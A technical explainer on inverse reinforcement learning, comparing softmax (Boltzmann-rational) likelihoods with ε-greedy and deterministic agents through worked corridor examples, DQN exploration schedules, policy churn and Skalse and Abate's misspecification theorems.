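# Inferring the reward of ε-greedy and deterministic agents: why softmax noise models fit badly and what to use instead

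## Inferring a reward from actions, and what the softmax model assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, a number that the agent receives at each step, and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects a lot of it. In the inverse problem, an observer watches the agent, knows how its surroundings respond to each action, and tries to work out which reward would explain its choices. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two motives for doing this. One is to train another system to imitate the agent, in which case any reward that produces the right behaviour will do. The other is to understand what the agent wants, and for that it matters whether the inferred reward is the true one.

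Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into actions, and especially about how it comes to make mistakes, since almost every agent sometimes does. The usual assumption is that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. Many trained agents don't follow this pattern. An agent trained by deep Q-learning (DQN), for example, uses a neural network to estimate how much each action is worth and takes the one with the highest estimate. When it explores, it picks an action at random, regardless of the estimates.

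### A corridor with a one-way door

An agent moves through five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Its position is the *state*. In every state it has four *actions*: left, right, up and down. Left and right move it one cell. Up and down run into a wall and leave it where it is, except that down in cell 3 takes it through a one-way door into a sealed room, where it stays forever whatever it does. Cells 1 and 5 are exits, and entering either ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 10 for entering cell 5 and nothing for anything else. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

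The *discount*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts nine-tenths as much. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. In cell 4, going right has a Q-value of 10. In cell 3, the exit is one step further away, so going right has a Q-value of 9. Going up in cell 3 wastes one step and has a Q-value of 8.1, going left wastes two and has a Q-value of 7.29, and going down through the door has a Q-value of 0.

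The *greedy action* is the one with the highest Q-value, which here is moving right. The *action gap* of any action is the greedy action's Q-value minus its own: 0.9 for up, 1.71 for left and 9 for the door. Moving up is a small mistake that bumps the agent into the ceiling, and the door's action gap is ten times as large.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the agent's actions as evidence about its reward in the ordinary statistical sense. The observer begins with a prior P(R) over candidate rewards. After seeing actions a₁ … a_k in states s₁ … s_k, the posterior is

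P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R).

The terms can be multiplied because Ramachandran and Amir assume a policy that stays fixed over time and does not depend on earlier steps. They offer several priors: a uniform one if the observer knows nothing about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian centred on zero if most states probably carry little reward, and one concentrated at the extremes if a few states are goals and the rest are not.

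The assumption about mistakes enters through the likelihood of a single action:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the Q-values are those that the candidate reward R implies. This is the *softmax noise model*; the literature also calls such an agent Boltzmann-rational. The *inverse temperature* β sets how steeply an action's probability falls as its gap grows. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β increases the agent approaches one that always takes the greedy action. Ramachandran and Amir, who write α for it, describe it as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well.

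Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

ln [P(a | s, R) / P(b | s, R)] = β × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

The log-odds of two actions are β times the difference between their Q-values, and nothing else about the actions matters. Log-odds are measured here in *nats*, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With β = 1, the agent in cell 3 prefers right to up by 0.9 nats, or about 2.5 to 1, and right to the door by 9 nats, or about 8,100 to 1.

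Suppose the observer thinks the reward of 10 is equally likely to be at the right exit or the left exit. The agent starts in cell 3 and goes right. With β = 1, that step has probability 0.63 if the reward is on the right and 0.11 if it is on the left, so the odds become about 5.5 to 1 in favor of the right. The agent then goes right again, from cell 4 through the right exit. If the reward were on the left, this step would lose 8.1 units of value, and the softmax model gives it a probability of about 0.00016, compared with 0.53 if the reward is on the right. The second step alone therefore multiplies the odds by about 3,300.

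The sum in the denominator depends on R, so it does not cancel when the observer compares two rewards. Ramachandran and Amir nonetheless absorb it into a constant because, they argue, their sampling algorithm needs only ratios of posterior densities. Under a third candidate that pays 10 at both exits, going right in cell 3 has a Q-value of 9, the same as under the first candidate, where only the right exit pays. Without the sum, the two candidates tie. With the sum, the step has probability 0.42 under the third candidate and 0.63 under the first. The step should favor the first candidate, because an agent indifferent between the exits would have gone left as often. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called Ramachandran and Amir's exponential form "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of their approach. They also used a softmax,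 but they wrote out the sum for every state and put a prior on β.

Even with a correct likelihood, an observer can't distinguish some rewards from one another. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every action probability unchanged. So does picking any number Φ(s) for each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, because this shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that rewards related in this way can still predict different behaviour once the environment changes. An observer who wants to predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment therefore needs a prior or some outside knowledge to choose among them.

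### Two arguments for the softmax

One argument for the softmax comes from maximum entropy. Suppose the observer knows only the average Q-value of the actions that the agent takes in some state, and wants the most spread-out distribution over actions with that average. Maximising the entropy −Σ p ln p under this constraint gives ln p(a) = β Q(a) + constant, which is the softmax, with β as the multiplier that enforces the average. The same formula describes an agent that maximises its expected Q-value plus 1/β times the entropy of its own choice. Soft Q-learning is one example; as Rawat and Rust recount, it adds an entropy term to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. But if the softmax is meant to represent the observer's ignorance, the argument applies only when the observer knows nothing beyond the average, and an observer who knows that the agent explores by uniform draws knows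 much more.

Economists reached the formula from another side. In a random utility model the agent never errs at all. It adds to each action's value a private shock that the observer cannot see, and then takes the action with the highest total. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, describe these shocks as a way to account for agents that sometimes take seemingly sub-optimal actions. Let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, so that a shock falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/σ)). If action a's total comes to x, then every rival b falls short of it with probability exp(−exp(−(x − Q(b))/σ)). Multiplying over the rivals turns the product of exponentials into the exponential of a sum, and averaging over x gives

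P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/σ),

the softmax with β = 1/σ. Rawat and Rust credit the static version to McFadden (1973) and its extension to sequences of choices to Rust (1987). They concede that the Gumbel assumption is restrictive. Its great merit is computational, since normal shocks, an equally natural choice, leave no closed formula.

The maximum causal entropy model, the other common way to add noise to an agent, also has softmax choice probabilities but computes them from different values. The Q-values in Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood assume optimal play after the present step. In the causal entropy model, the agent expects to keep randomising, and the value of its future includes the entropy of its later choices. The best Q-value in the next state is therefore replaced by (1/β) ln Σ_b exp(β Q(s′, b)), where the Q-values are themselves "soft". Over several steps, the economists'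 random utility argument also supports soft Q-values rather than Ramachandran and Amir's, because an agent that will face new shocks at later steps expects to choose the best option given those shocks. Sanghvi and colleagues show that Rust's estimator and the causal entropy method coincide when the reward is a linear function of known features. The two kinds of Q-value agree when only one choice remains and converge as β grows, but they can differ greatly at low β. With β = 1, the sealed room has an ordinary value of 0 but a soft value of ln 4 / (1 − 0.9), about 13.9, which is more than the reward for exiting, because every future choice among four useless actions adds ln 4. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier related method, puts its distribution over whole sequences of decisions instead of single actions.

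### The ε-greedy rule beside the softmax

Ramachandran and Amir did see that some agents fall outside their model. Their first assumption is that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, and the example they give of what this excludes is an agent that explores with an ε-greedy policy. (Their experiments used a Q-learner that they stopped short of convergence and a planner that looked a fixed number of steps ahead. On both, the method came closer to the true reward than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell.)

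An ε-greedy agent draws its action uniformly from all n actions with probability ε, the *exploration rate*, and otherwise takes the greedy action. The uniform draw can land on the greedy action too, so the probabilities are

- 1 − ε + ε/n for the greedy action,
- ε/n for each of the others.

With four actions and ε = 0.05, the greedy action has probability 0.9625 and each other action 0.0125.

Some authors use ε for the total probability of all non-greedy actions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do this in *Agents and Devices*, noting that it departs from the standard rule and explaining that it lets them integrate over ε. Rawat and Rust also describe the agent as taking a random *suboptimal* action with probability ε. Under this convention, the agent above has ε = 0.0375, because a quarter of its random draws select the greedy action. Using 0.05 without converting it would give each wrong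 action a probability of 0.0167 instead of 0.0125, which is a third too high. With only two actions, the probability would be twice as high as it should be.

If every wrong action has the same gap g, one value of β makes the two rules' distributions identical, because the softmax then gives all the wrong actions the same probability, as the ε-greedy rule does. The greedy action must be 0.9625/0.0125 = 77 times as likely as any other, so βg must equal ln 77, or about 4.34. For a single choice among four boxes, one of which holds 10 and the rest nothing, this gives β = 0.434. But the same β must also match the ε-greedy rule in every other state. If a second set of boxes held a prize of 5, this β would make the prize box only about 9 times as likely as each other box, while the ε-greedy agent's ratio would stay at 77.

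Once gaps differ within a state, no β works. In cell 3 of the corridor, a β of about 3.66 gives the greedy action the right probability, and the rest comes out like this:

| Action in cell 3 | Action gap | Softmax, β ≈ 3.66 | ε-greedy, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.9625 | 0.9625 |
| Up (wall) | 0.9 | 0.0357 | 0.0125 |
| Left | 1.71 | 0.0018 | 0.0125 |
| Down (door) | 9 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0125 |

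The ε-greedy agent goes through the door once in 80 visits to the cell, whereas under the softmax model it would do so about once in 200 trillion visits.

Random utility helps explain the disagreement. Under softmax, the agent takes a worse action only when the Gumbel shocks outweigh the gap in Q-values, which rarely happens when the gap is large. An ε-greedy agent behaves as if its shocks were zero on most steps and, with probability ε, so large for every action that the Q-values have no effect, so the size of the gap doesn't change how often it takes a worse action.

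The same difference changes how much the observer learns from each step. In the corridor, with β = 1, the agent's first move to the right favoured the right exit by 5.5 to 1 and its second by 3,300 to 1, because the second would have been a much worse mistake if the reward were on the left. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.05, each move is greedy only if the reward is on the right, so each favours the right exit by exactly 77 to 1.

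## First step: establish how the agent picks its actions

The odds of 77 to 1 hold only for ε = 0.05. With ε = 0.01, each move to the right would favour the right exit by 397 to 1. With ε = 1, where most DQN training runs begin, it would favour neither exit. Before choosing a likelihood, the observer needs to know whether the log comes from training or testing and what the exploration rate was at each step. The observer also needs to know how the agent breaks ties and whether the environment sometimes executes a different action from the one the agent chose. This information is usually in the agent's code and configuration file. Without them, the observer has to infer it from the log.

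### Exploration rates in training and testing

Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained the original DQN on Atari games with an ε that fell linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there. They tested the trained agent with an ε of 0.05.

Recent agents mostly keep the shape of this schedule but end at a lower ε. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives 0.05 as a typical final value during training. The DQN in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes from 1 to 0.01. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) uses the same range over a million frames for a Double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values. For Pinball, a smaller game, the same paper lists a single value of 0.1.

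Some schedules are much shorter. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the agent has only 100,000 steps, and ε drops from 1 to 0.01 within the first 2,001. If the drop is linear, the agent makes about 1,010 random draws in those steps and 980 in the rest. An observer who applied the run's average rate of about 0.02 to every step would treat an early move as evidence of nearly 200 to 1, when it is almost no evidence at all. The network doesn't start learning until step 2,000. Before that, even the greedy actions come from random initial weights, so the observer should discard those steps.

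In a distributed agent, many copies of the agent (*actors*) play at once and send their experience to one learner, and ε may differ between them. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, gave all 192 actors a fixed ε of 0.01 in a variant of R2D2, a distributed DQN with a memory. Other systems give each actor its own ε, which in Ape-X (Horgan and colleagues, 2018) ranges from 0.4 down to less than 0.001. With four actions, the greedy action is 7 times as likely as any other at the highest ε and about 6,000 times as likely at the lowest, so the observer can't weigh a step from such a log without knowing which actor took it.

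### When the algorithm's name is not enough

Rainbow, a widely used successor to DQN, replaces ε-greedy exploration with noisy networks, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*. These networks have random weights whose spread is learned. The agent draws the noise, recomputes its action values and takes the action with the highest value. The noise often leads it to choose an action that is nearly as good as the best one, but rarely a disastrous one. This makes a noisy network more like the random utility model than like an ε-greedy agent, although its shocks need not be Gumbel and some of them are shared across actions.

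The Rainbow agent in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* has these noisy layers. *ARM-FM* (2025) lists ordinary ε-greedy exploration for its Rainbow agent, with ε falling from 1 to 0.05 over the first tenth of training. So an observer who knows only that the agent is Rainbow can't tell which kind of mistake to expect.

The training algorithm may also have nothing to do with how the logged actions were picked. To generate demonstrations for testing their inference method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trained a relative of DQN on a lunar landing task and a driving task. They then sampled its actions from a softmax over the learned Q-values, with β = 3 for landing and β = 5 for driving, so the softmax model is correct for those logs by construction.

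### Ties

Suppose the reward of 10 is at both ends of the corridor. Left and right then have the same Q-value in cell 3. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent facing such a tie splits its greedy choices evenly among the best actions. A program may instead take whichever of them comes first in its list.

The tie-breaking rule affects what an observer can infer from a move. With ε = 0.05 and random tie-breaking, an agent rewarded at both exits goes right from cell 3 with probability 0.4875, compared with 0.9625 if only the right exit is rewarded, so each move to the right favours the single exit by about 2 to 1. If the agent always breaks ties in favour of right, the probability is 0.9625 under both rewards, and the observer can't distinguish them from any number of such moves.

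A neural network rarely gives two actions exactly the same estimate, even when their true values are equal, and a frozen network ranks the same one higher every time. This acts as a tie-breaking rule that is fixed within each state but varies between states in ways the observer can't predict from the reward.

### Environments that alter the action

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) introduced *sticky actions*. At each time step, with some probability, the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets this probability to 0.25.

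If the log records the actions that the agent chose, stickiness affects the likelihood only by changing the dynamics that the observer uses to compute Q-values. If it records the executed actions, an agent that has just gone up and now chooses right will seem to choose up again one time in four, even if it never explores. These apparent mistakes always repeat the previous action, so they are far from uniform. Frame skipping reduces the problem. Atari agents commonly choose an action once every four frames, but the environment randomly determines on each frame whether to repeat the previous action, so the old action lasts through all four frames only once in 256 decisions.

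The gridworld of Bajgar and colleagues has a simpler disturbance, in which a random action replaces the chosen one with probability 0.1. In a log of executed actions, a greedy agent in this gridworld looks like an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1, but the two may prefer different actions. Slips in the environment are part of the dynamics, so they lower the value of walking near a hazard, and an optimal agent keeps its distance. Whether an agent also allows for its *own* random actions depends on how it learns.

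### Which Q-values belong in the likelihood

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max_b Q(s′, b),

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The maximum stands for a future in which the agent always takes the best action. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, moves its estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next, including any exploratory one. Q-learning therefore learns values that ignore future exploration, and SARSA learns values that include it.

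Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* shows the difference on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping onto the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are undiscounted, and ε stays at 0.1.

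The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps. Q-learning finds it because it is optimal for an agent that never explores. But exploration gives this agent a 1 in 40 chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares along the edge, or about 22% per crossing. SARSA learns to go through the upper part of the grid, which takes 17 steps along the top row, and collects more reward during training. If ε gradually fell to zero, both would end up on the shortest path.

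Suppose an observer scores the SARSA agent's moves with optimal Q-values. From the square above the start, climbing another row has an action gap of 2, since the agent will have to come back down. The ε-greedy rule gives such a move a probability of 1 in 40, but the agent makes it on almost every walk. The observer will favour a different reward that explains the detour, perhaps one with a penalty on the squares near the edge that the true reward doesn't have.

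For a SARSA agent, the likelihood needs the Q-values of the exploring policy, meaning the expected reward from taking an action and continuing to explore at rate ε afterwards. These values depend on ε as well as on the candidate reward. For a DQN with the target above, the optimal Q-values are the right ones. (In the corridor the choice makes no difference to the greedy actions, because there is no way around cell 3.)

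Many current agents fall somewhere in between. Rainbow sums the rewards from several steps before it takes the maximum (three in *ARM-FM*), and the R2D2 variant of Schaul and colleagues uses five. Unless training corrects for them, exploratory actions in those steps affect the learned values. With ε at 0.01, the effect should be small.

The observer must also establish which reward the agent learned from. Mnih and colleagues clipped every Atari reward to its sign (−1, 0 or 1). An agent trained this way is indifferent between a 10-point target and a 200-point target that it can reach equally soon. Even a perfect inference from its behaviour would recover the clipped reward, which can differ considerably from the game's score.

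### Learned values keep moving

A DQN is trained to approximate optimal Q-values, but it acts on the network's current estimates, which change fast enough during training to alter its choices. Schaul and colleagues measured this *policy churn* on 15 Atari games by comparing the greedy action before and after a single update, using states from the agent's stored experience. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update in the Double DQN agent and about 6% in the R2D2 variant. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

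Most of this movement doesn't seem to improve the agent. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update.

The change is possible because a network uses the same weights for every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training on one small batch unexpectedly shifts the outputs for states outside that batch. Whether a shift changes the greedy action depends on the gap between the actions' values. In cell 3 of the corridor, right is worth 0.9 more than up, so up can't overtake right while each estimate is within 0.45 of its true value. The door could overtake right only if at least one of their two estimates were off by 4.5 or more.

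Schaul and colleagues found support for this explanation. When they used a learning rule that deliberately lowers the values of the non-greedy actions, the gaps grew and churn fell substantially. In Catch, a toy game small enough to compute the true values, the changes after convergence were concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference. But small gaps can't be the only cause. In the Atari games, most swaps were between actions with different effects, and churn dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. Their best explanation is noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect every state.

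They also set ε to 0 after the first 2% of training, and in many games the Double DQN still learned well because changes in the greedy action alone supplied enough variety. They suspect that this variety favours nearly optimal actions, unlike uniform exploration. If so, a training log contains two kinds of mistakes: uniform draws, which occur at any gap, and swaps of the greedy action, which occur mostly where the gap is small. A test log from a frozen network has no swaps, but the network repeats its remaining errors on every visit to the same state, which can mislead the observer more than random mistakes do.

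### Two tests on the log

The first test is whether the agent picks an action less often as the action's gap grows. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 visits to cell 3, for four agents that might have produced the log. The last agent is ε-greedy, but its learned values rank *up* above *right* on 5% of visits.

| Agent | Right | Up (gap 0.9) | Left (gap 1.71) | Door (gap 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
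| Always greedy | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.05 | 9,625 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Softmax, β ≈ 3.66 | 9,625 | 357 | 18 | 0 |
| ε-greedy with churn | 9,150 | 600 | 125 | 125 |

A count of 125 typically varies by about 11 in either direction by chance, so the observer could easily tell these agents apart. Far fewer visits may be enough. In 400 visits, the ε-greedy agent should go through the door about five times, with a 0.7% chance of never doing so. Under the softmax model, even one passage would be extremely unlikely.

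The observer should look at more than the first drop in counts. The churning agent's counts fall from up to left, as they would under softmax, but then level off, whereas softmax counts keep falling.

The observer doesn't need to know ε for this test. The non-greedy actions are equally likely at any exploration rate, so as long as the greedy action stayed the same, their counts should be equal even if ε changed during the log or differed between actors. Sticky actions can skew the counts if the log records executed actions. The observer can check for this by splitting the counts by the preceding action and seeing whether that action is over-represented.

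The harder problem is that the gaps depend on the reward the observer is trying to infer. If the network's own values are available, the observer can compute the gaps from them and plot the logarithm of each action's frequency, relative to the greedy action's, against its gap. Under softmax the points fall on a line with slope −β, and under the ε-greedy rule the non-greedy actions all lie at the same height. Without the network's values, the observer has to compute the gaps from each candidate reward, and a wrong candidate can put the actions in the wrong order.

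Equal counts for the wrong actions are easier to interpret than unequal ones, because an ε-greedy agent produces them whatever the gaps are. But softmax also gives equal counts when all the wrong actions have the same gap, as in the four-box example. So the observer should check several states, including some where one wrong action is clearly worse than another under every plausible reward.

The second test is whether the agent makes the same choice on every visit to a state. A frozen network with no exploration always will, unless it breaks exact ties at random. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 will depart from its usual action on about 375 of 10,000 visits. Short logs aren't enough to tell the two apart, because such an agent has a 47% chance of never departing over 20 visits. That chance falls to 5% after about 80 visits, or about 400 if ε is 0.01. The observer can pool visits to different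 states by counting departures from the usual action in every state that the agent visits repeatedly.

A softmax agent with a large β also repeats its choices in states where the gaps between action values are large. It can be distinguished from a frozen greedy agent in states where two actions have slightly different values, because the softmax agent will switch between them while the greedy agent keeps making the same choice.

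If the agent does vary its choice, the timing may help explain why. Exploratory draws are independent, so they produce isolated departures from the usual action. A change in which action has the highest learned value lasts until another update reverses it. In Double DQN, the greedy action changes at a rate of 9 or 10% per update, with an update every four decisions, so it lasts about 40 decisions on average. Runs of the same departure therefore appear only in states that the agent revisits within that time.

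Both tests require the observer to recognise when the agent's network receives the same state again. Two moments that look identical on the screen can be different states to the network, because a DQN for Atari typically receives the last four frames, and an agent with a memory may react to something that happened much earlier.

For Atari, counting distinct episodes can help show whether an agent is deterministic. In the Double DQN experiments of Schaul and colleagues, the environment's only randomness was the 0 to 30 idle actions at the start of each episode. A frozen agent that always takes its greedy action can therefore play at most 31 different episodes of a game. If 100 recorded episodes are all different, the agent was exploring, its network was still changing, or the environment had some other source of randomness, such as sticky actions.

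## What a softmax fit gets wrong and right about an ε-greedy agent

An observer who has found that an agent is ε-greedy may still fit a softmax model to its log, hoping that adjusting β will compensate for the difference. With plenty of data and no restrictions on the rewards, the fitted model still identifies the agent's best behaviour. But it gives badly wrong estimates of how much reward the agent loses through its mistakes, and an observer who uses it to choose between a few candidate goals can pick the wrong one.

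### How the log determines β

For a given candidate reward, the observer can choose the β that makes the logged actions most probable. Write g(a) for the gap of action a. Subtracting the greedy action's Q-value from every Q-value in a state leaves the softmax unchanged, so

ln P(a | s) = −β g(a) − ln Σ_b exp(−β g(b)).

Add this up over all the steps in the log and differentiate with respect to β. Each step contributes the gap that the model expects, Σ_b P(b | s) g(b), minus the gap of the action that the agent took. The total is zero when

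mean gap predicted by the model = mean gap observed in the log.

Only one β can satisfy this condition, because the slope of the log-likelihood falls as β increases (the second derivative is minus the summed variance of the gaps under the model). If the agent never errs, the observed mean gap is zero and no finite β satisfies the condition. The next section covers this case.

The condition depends on the agent's mistakes only through the average value they lose, so one mistake that loses 10 has the same effect as a hundred that lose 0.1 each. Large mistakes contribute little to a softmax agent's average loss, but they can account for nearly all of an ε-greedy agent's.

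In cell 3 of the five-cell corridor, a β of 3.66 gives the greedy action its true probability of 0.9625. The most probable β is lower, about 2.17, because the fit has to account for the occasional loss of 9 at the door. At this lower β, the greedy action's probability drops to 0.86, and the predicted rate of bumping into the ceiling is 12% of visits, ten times the true rate.

### A corridor with cheap mistakes and one disaster

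The distortion grows when the gaps differ more in size. Consider a longer corridor with the same four actions and no discounting, where a moving floor carries the agent to the next cell whatever it does, except at one door. In an ordinary cell, going right gives a reward of 0 and each other action gives −0.1, so all three wrong actions have a gap of 0.1 at a *corridor step*. At the *door step*, up and left still have a gap of 0.1, but down has a gap of 10 because it takes the agent through a one-way door, so it misses the reward of 10 at the end of the corridor. The agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.05.

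At a corridor step, the agent takes each of the three wrong actions with probability 0.0125 and loses 0.1 when it does, so its average loss is 3 × 0.0125 × 0.1 = 0.00375. The softmax predicts the same loss when each wrong action is 77 times less likely than the greedy one, which gives β = 10 × ln 77, or about 43.4. Because the wrong actions all lose the same amount, the softmax with this β matches the agent's action probabilities at that step exactly.

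At the door step, the average loss is 0.0125 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 10) = 0.1275, and 98% of it comes from the door. The softmax predicts the same average loss when β = 0.40. The table compares the two fits at this step.

| Action at the door step | Gap | Agent | Softmax, β = 43.4 | Softmax, β = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.9625 | 0.975 | 0.34 |
| Up | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.013 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.013 | 0.33 |
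| Down (door) | 10 | 0.0125 | about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ | 0.006 |

The fit with β = 0.40 can make one disaster in 80 visits plausible only by assigning almost equal probabilities to right, up and left. It gives the greedy action a probability of 0.34, although the agent takes it 96% of the time.

A single step can determine which of the two fits we get. Suppose the log holds 80 visits to the door cell, where the agent went right 77 times and took each of the other three actions once. The best β is 0.40, but it rises to 43.4 if we delete the one passage through the door. With the passage included, the log-likelihood is about −90 nats under the best softmax, −111 under a uniformly random policy, and −16 under the agent's true probabilities.

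When a log contains both kinds of step, the fitted β suits neither. If the agent passes 20 ordinary cells for every door cell, the best β is about 33.2. The model then predicts wrong moves on 9.8% of corridor steps, against a true rate of 3.75%, and still gives going through the door a probability of practically zero. A larger penalty for the door makes the problem worse. If the penalty were 1,000, a fit to the door steps alone would give β = 0.0033, even though the agent's behavior would be unchanged.

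### How one exploratory step produces the wrong goal

Suppose the observer doesn't know the reward and has two candidates. Under goal A, the prize is at the end of the corridor, and the costs are those above. Under goal B, the prize of 10 is behind the door. B also changes the small costs in 10 of the 20 ordinary cells before the door, so that moving up is free and moving right costs 0.1.

The agent is pursuing A. It goes right 20 times, which is the best move under A every time and a wrong move under B 10 of those times. At the door cell it explores and randomly picks down.

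Suppose the observer uses β = 43.4, which describes the agent's corridor steps perfectly. Each of the 10 moves that would be wrong under B favours A by 43.4 × 0.1 = 4.34 nats, so together they favour A by 43.4 nats. The other 10 moves favour neither goal. The step through the door loses 10 under A and is the best action under B, so it favours B by 434 nats. Overall, the softmax model favours B by about 391 nats, or odds of roughly 10¹⁷⁰ to 1.

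Changing β would not make the softmax model favour A. The agent lost 10 units of value if its goal was A and only 1 if its goal was B, and the relative likelihood of the two goals depends mostly on these totals. The softmax denominators differ only at the door step, where they also favour B. With β = 0.40, B is still favoured by 4.6 nats, or about 100 to 1.

Nor does it help to fit β separately for each goal. Under A, the agent lost more in these 21 steps than the 4.05 that it would have lost on average by acting at random, so the best β is 0. Under B, the best β is about 11. This reduces B's lead to 4.3 nats, which is still about 70 to 1. (The ε-greedy likelihood, which a later section applies to the same history, favours A.)

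The agent goes through the door only once in 80 visits, so an observer who sees a second walk will probably correct the mistake. If the agent goes right all the way, that walk favours A by about 478 nats, more than enough to outweigh the first.

### The agent's optimal behaviour survives

The best argument for using a softmax anyway comes from Skalse and Abate. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the exact conditions under which an observer who wrongly models the agent as a softmax still infers a reward with the right optimal policies. The agent must take every action with positive probability in every state, and its most probable actions must be exactly the optimal ones. It doesn't matter how the remaining probability is distributed.

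The proof is short. Any policy that gives every action positive probability is the softmax policy of some reward. To find one, set

Q(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a be Q(s, a) − γ max_b Q(s′, b). These Q-values satisfy the equation that defines optimal Q-values for that reward, and their softmax is π. So a softmax observer with enough data can always reproduce what the agent does. In the reward that the observer infers, the best actions are those that the agent takes most often. By assumption, these are also the best actions under the true reward.

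An ε-greedy agent meets both conditions if it breaks ties at random. Suppose k of the n actions in a state are tied for the highest Q-value. The agent takes each of them with probability (1 − ε)/k + ε/n and each other action with probability ε/n. If 0 < ε < 1, every action has positive probability, and each tied action is more probable than each of the others by (1 − ε)/k. This holds even if ε differs from state to state.

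In the corridor with β = 43.4, the recipe gives every wrong action, including the door, a gap of 0.1. The observer correctly infers that the agent should always go right.

By contrast, Skalse and Abate show that a model of a perfectly optimal agent is not robust to any misspecification in this sense. Their theorem doesn't cover the maximum causal entropy model, because that model's agent may prefer a suboptimal action, such as entering the sealed room when β = 1.

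The theorem requires the agent's usual action to be optimal. A DQN that ranks a suboptimal action first in some state breaks this condition there, and the observer will infer that the action is optimal. The SARSA agent on the cliff grid also breaks the condition, so a softmax fit will yield a reward that makes its detour optimal.

### The cost of mistakes does not survive

To compare imperfect policies, for example to decide which of two flawed agents does less harm, an observer needs to know more than which policies are optimal. The inferred reward must rank *all* policies in the same order as the true reward.

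Skalse and Abate first establish that two rewards do this exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor, by the shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. A softmax policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution between outcomes once the observer assumes a β, so a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. By Theorem 3.2, the softmax model tolerates no other kind of error. The agent must be a softmax agent, though its β may differ from the observer's and may even depend on the reward.

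An ε-greedy agent doesn't choose actions by softmax. It favors the best action over each wrong one by 77 to 1, and the softmax model converts those odds into a value gap of 4.34/β for every wrong action, however bad that action really is. The fit therefore makes the door look no worse than a misstep in the corridor.

This can reverse the comparison between two policies. The first goes up in two of the ordinary cells and right everywhere else, including at the door cell. The second goes right in every ordinary cell and then through the door. Under the true reward, the first loses 0.2 and the second loses 10. Under the reward inferred with β = 43.4, the first still loses 0.2 but the second loses only 0.1, so the observer would recommend the second, which ends in the sealed room.

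More data won't correct this, since the agent takes the three wrong actions equally often. A prior that favours rewards under which some mistakes are very bad won't correct it either if the inferred reward must reproduce the agent's behaviour, because every reward that does so gives the door a gap of 4.34/β. Skalse and Abate (2024) restate both theorems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and prove more generally that whether either guarantee holds does not depend on which of the compatible rewards the learning algorithm selects.

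### Why the theorem doesn't prevent the wrong verdict

B scored 391 nats higher than A under the softmax model, which is consistent with the guarantee that a softmax observer finds the right optimal policies. The guarantee assumes that the observer has unlimited data and can find a reward whose softmax policy matches the agent's. The observer in the corridor had only 21 steps and two candidate rewards. With β fixed at 43.4, neither reward reproduces an agent that goes through the door once in 80 visits.

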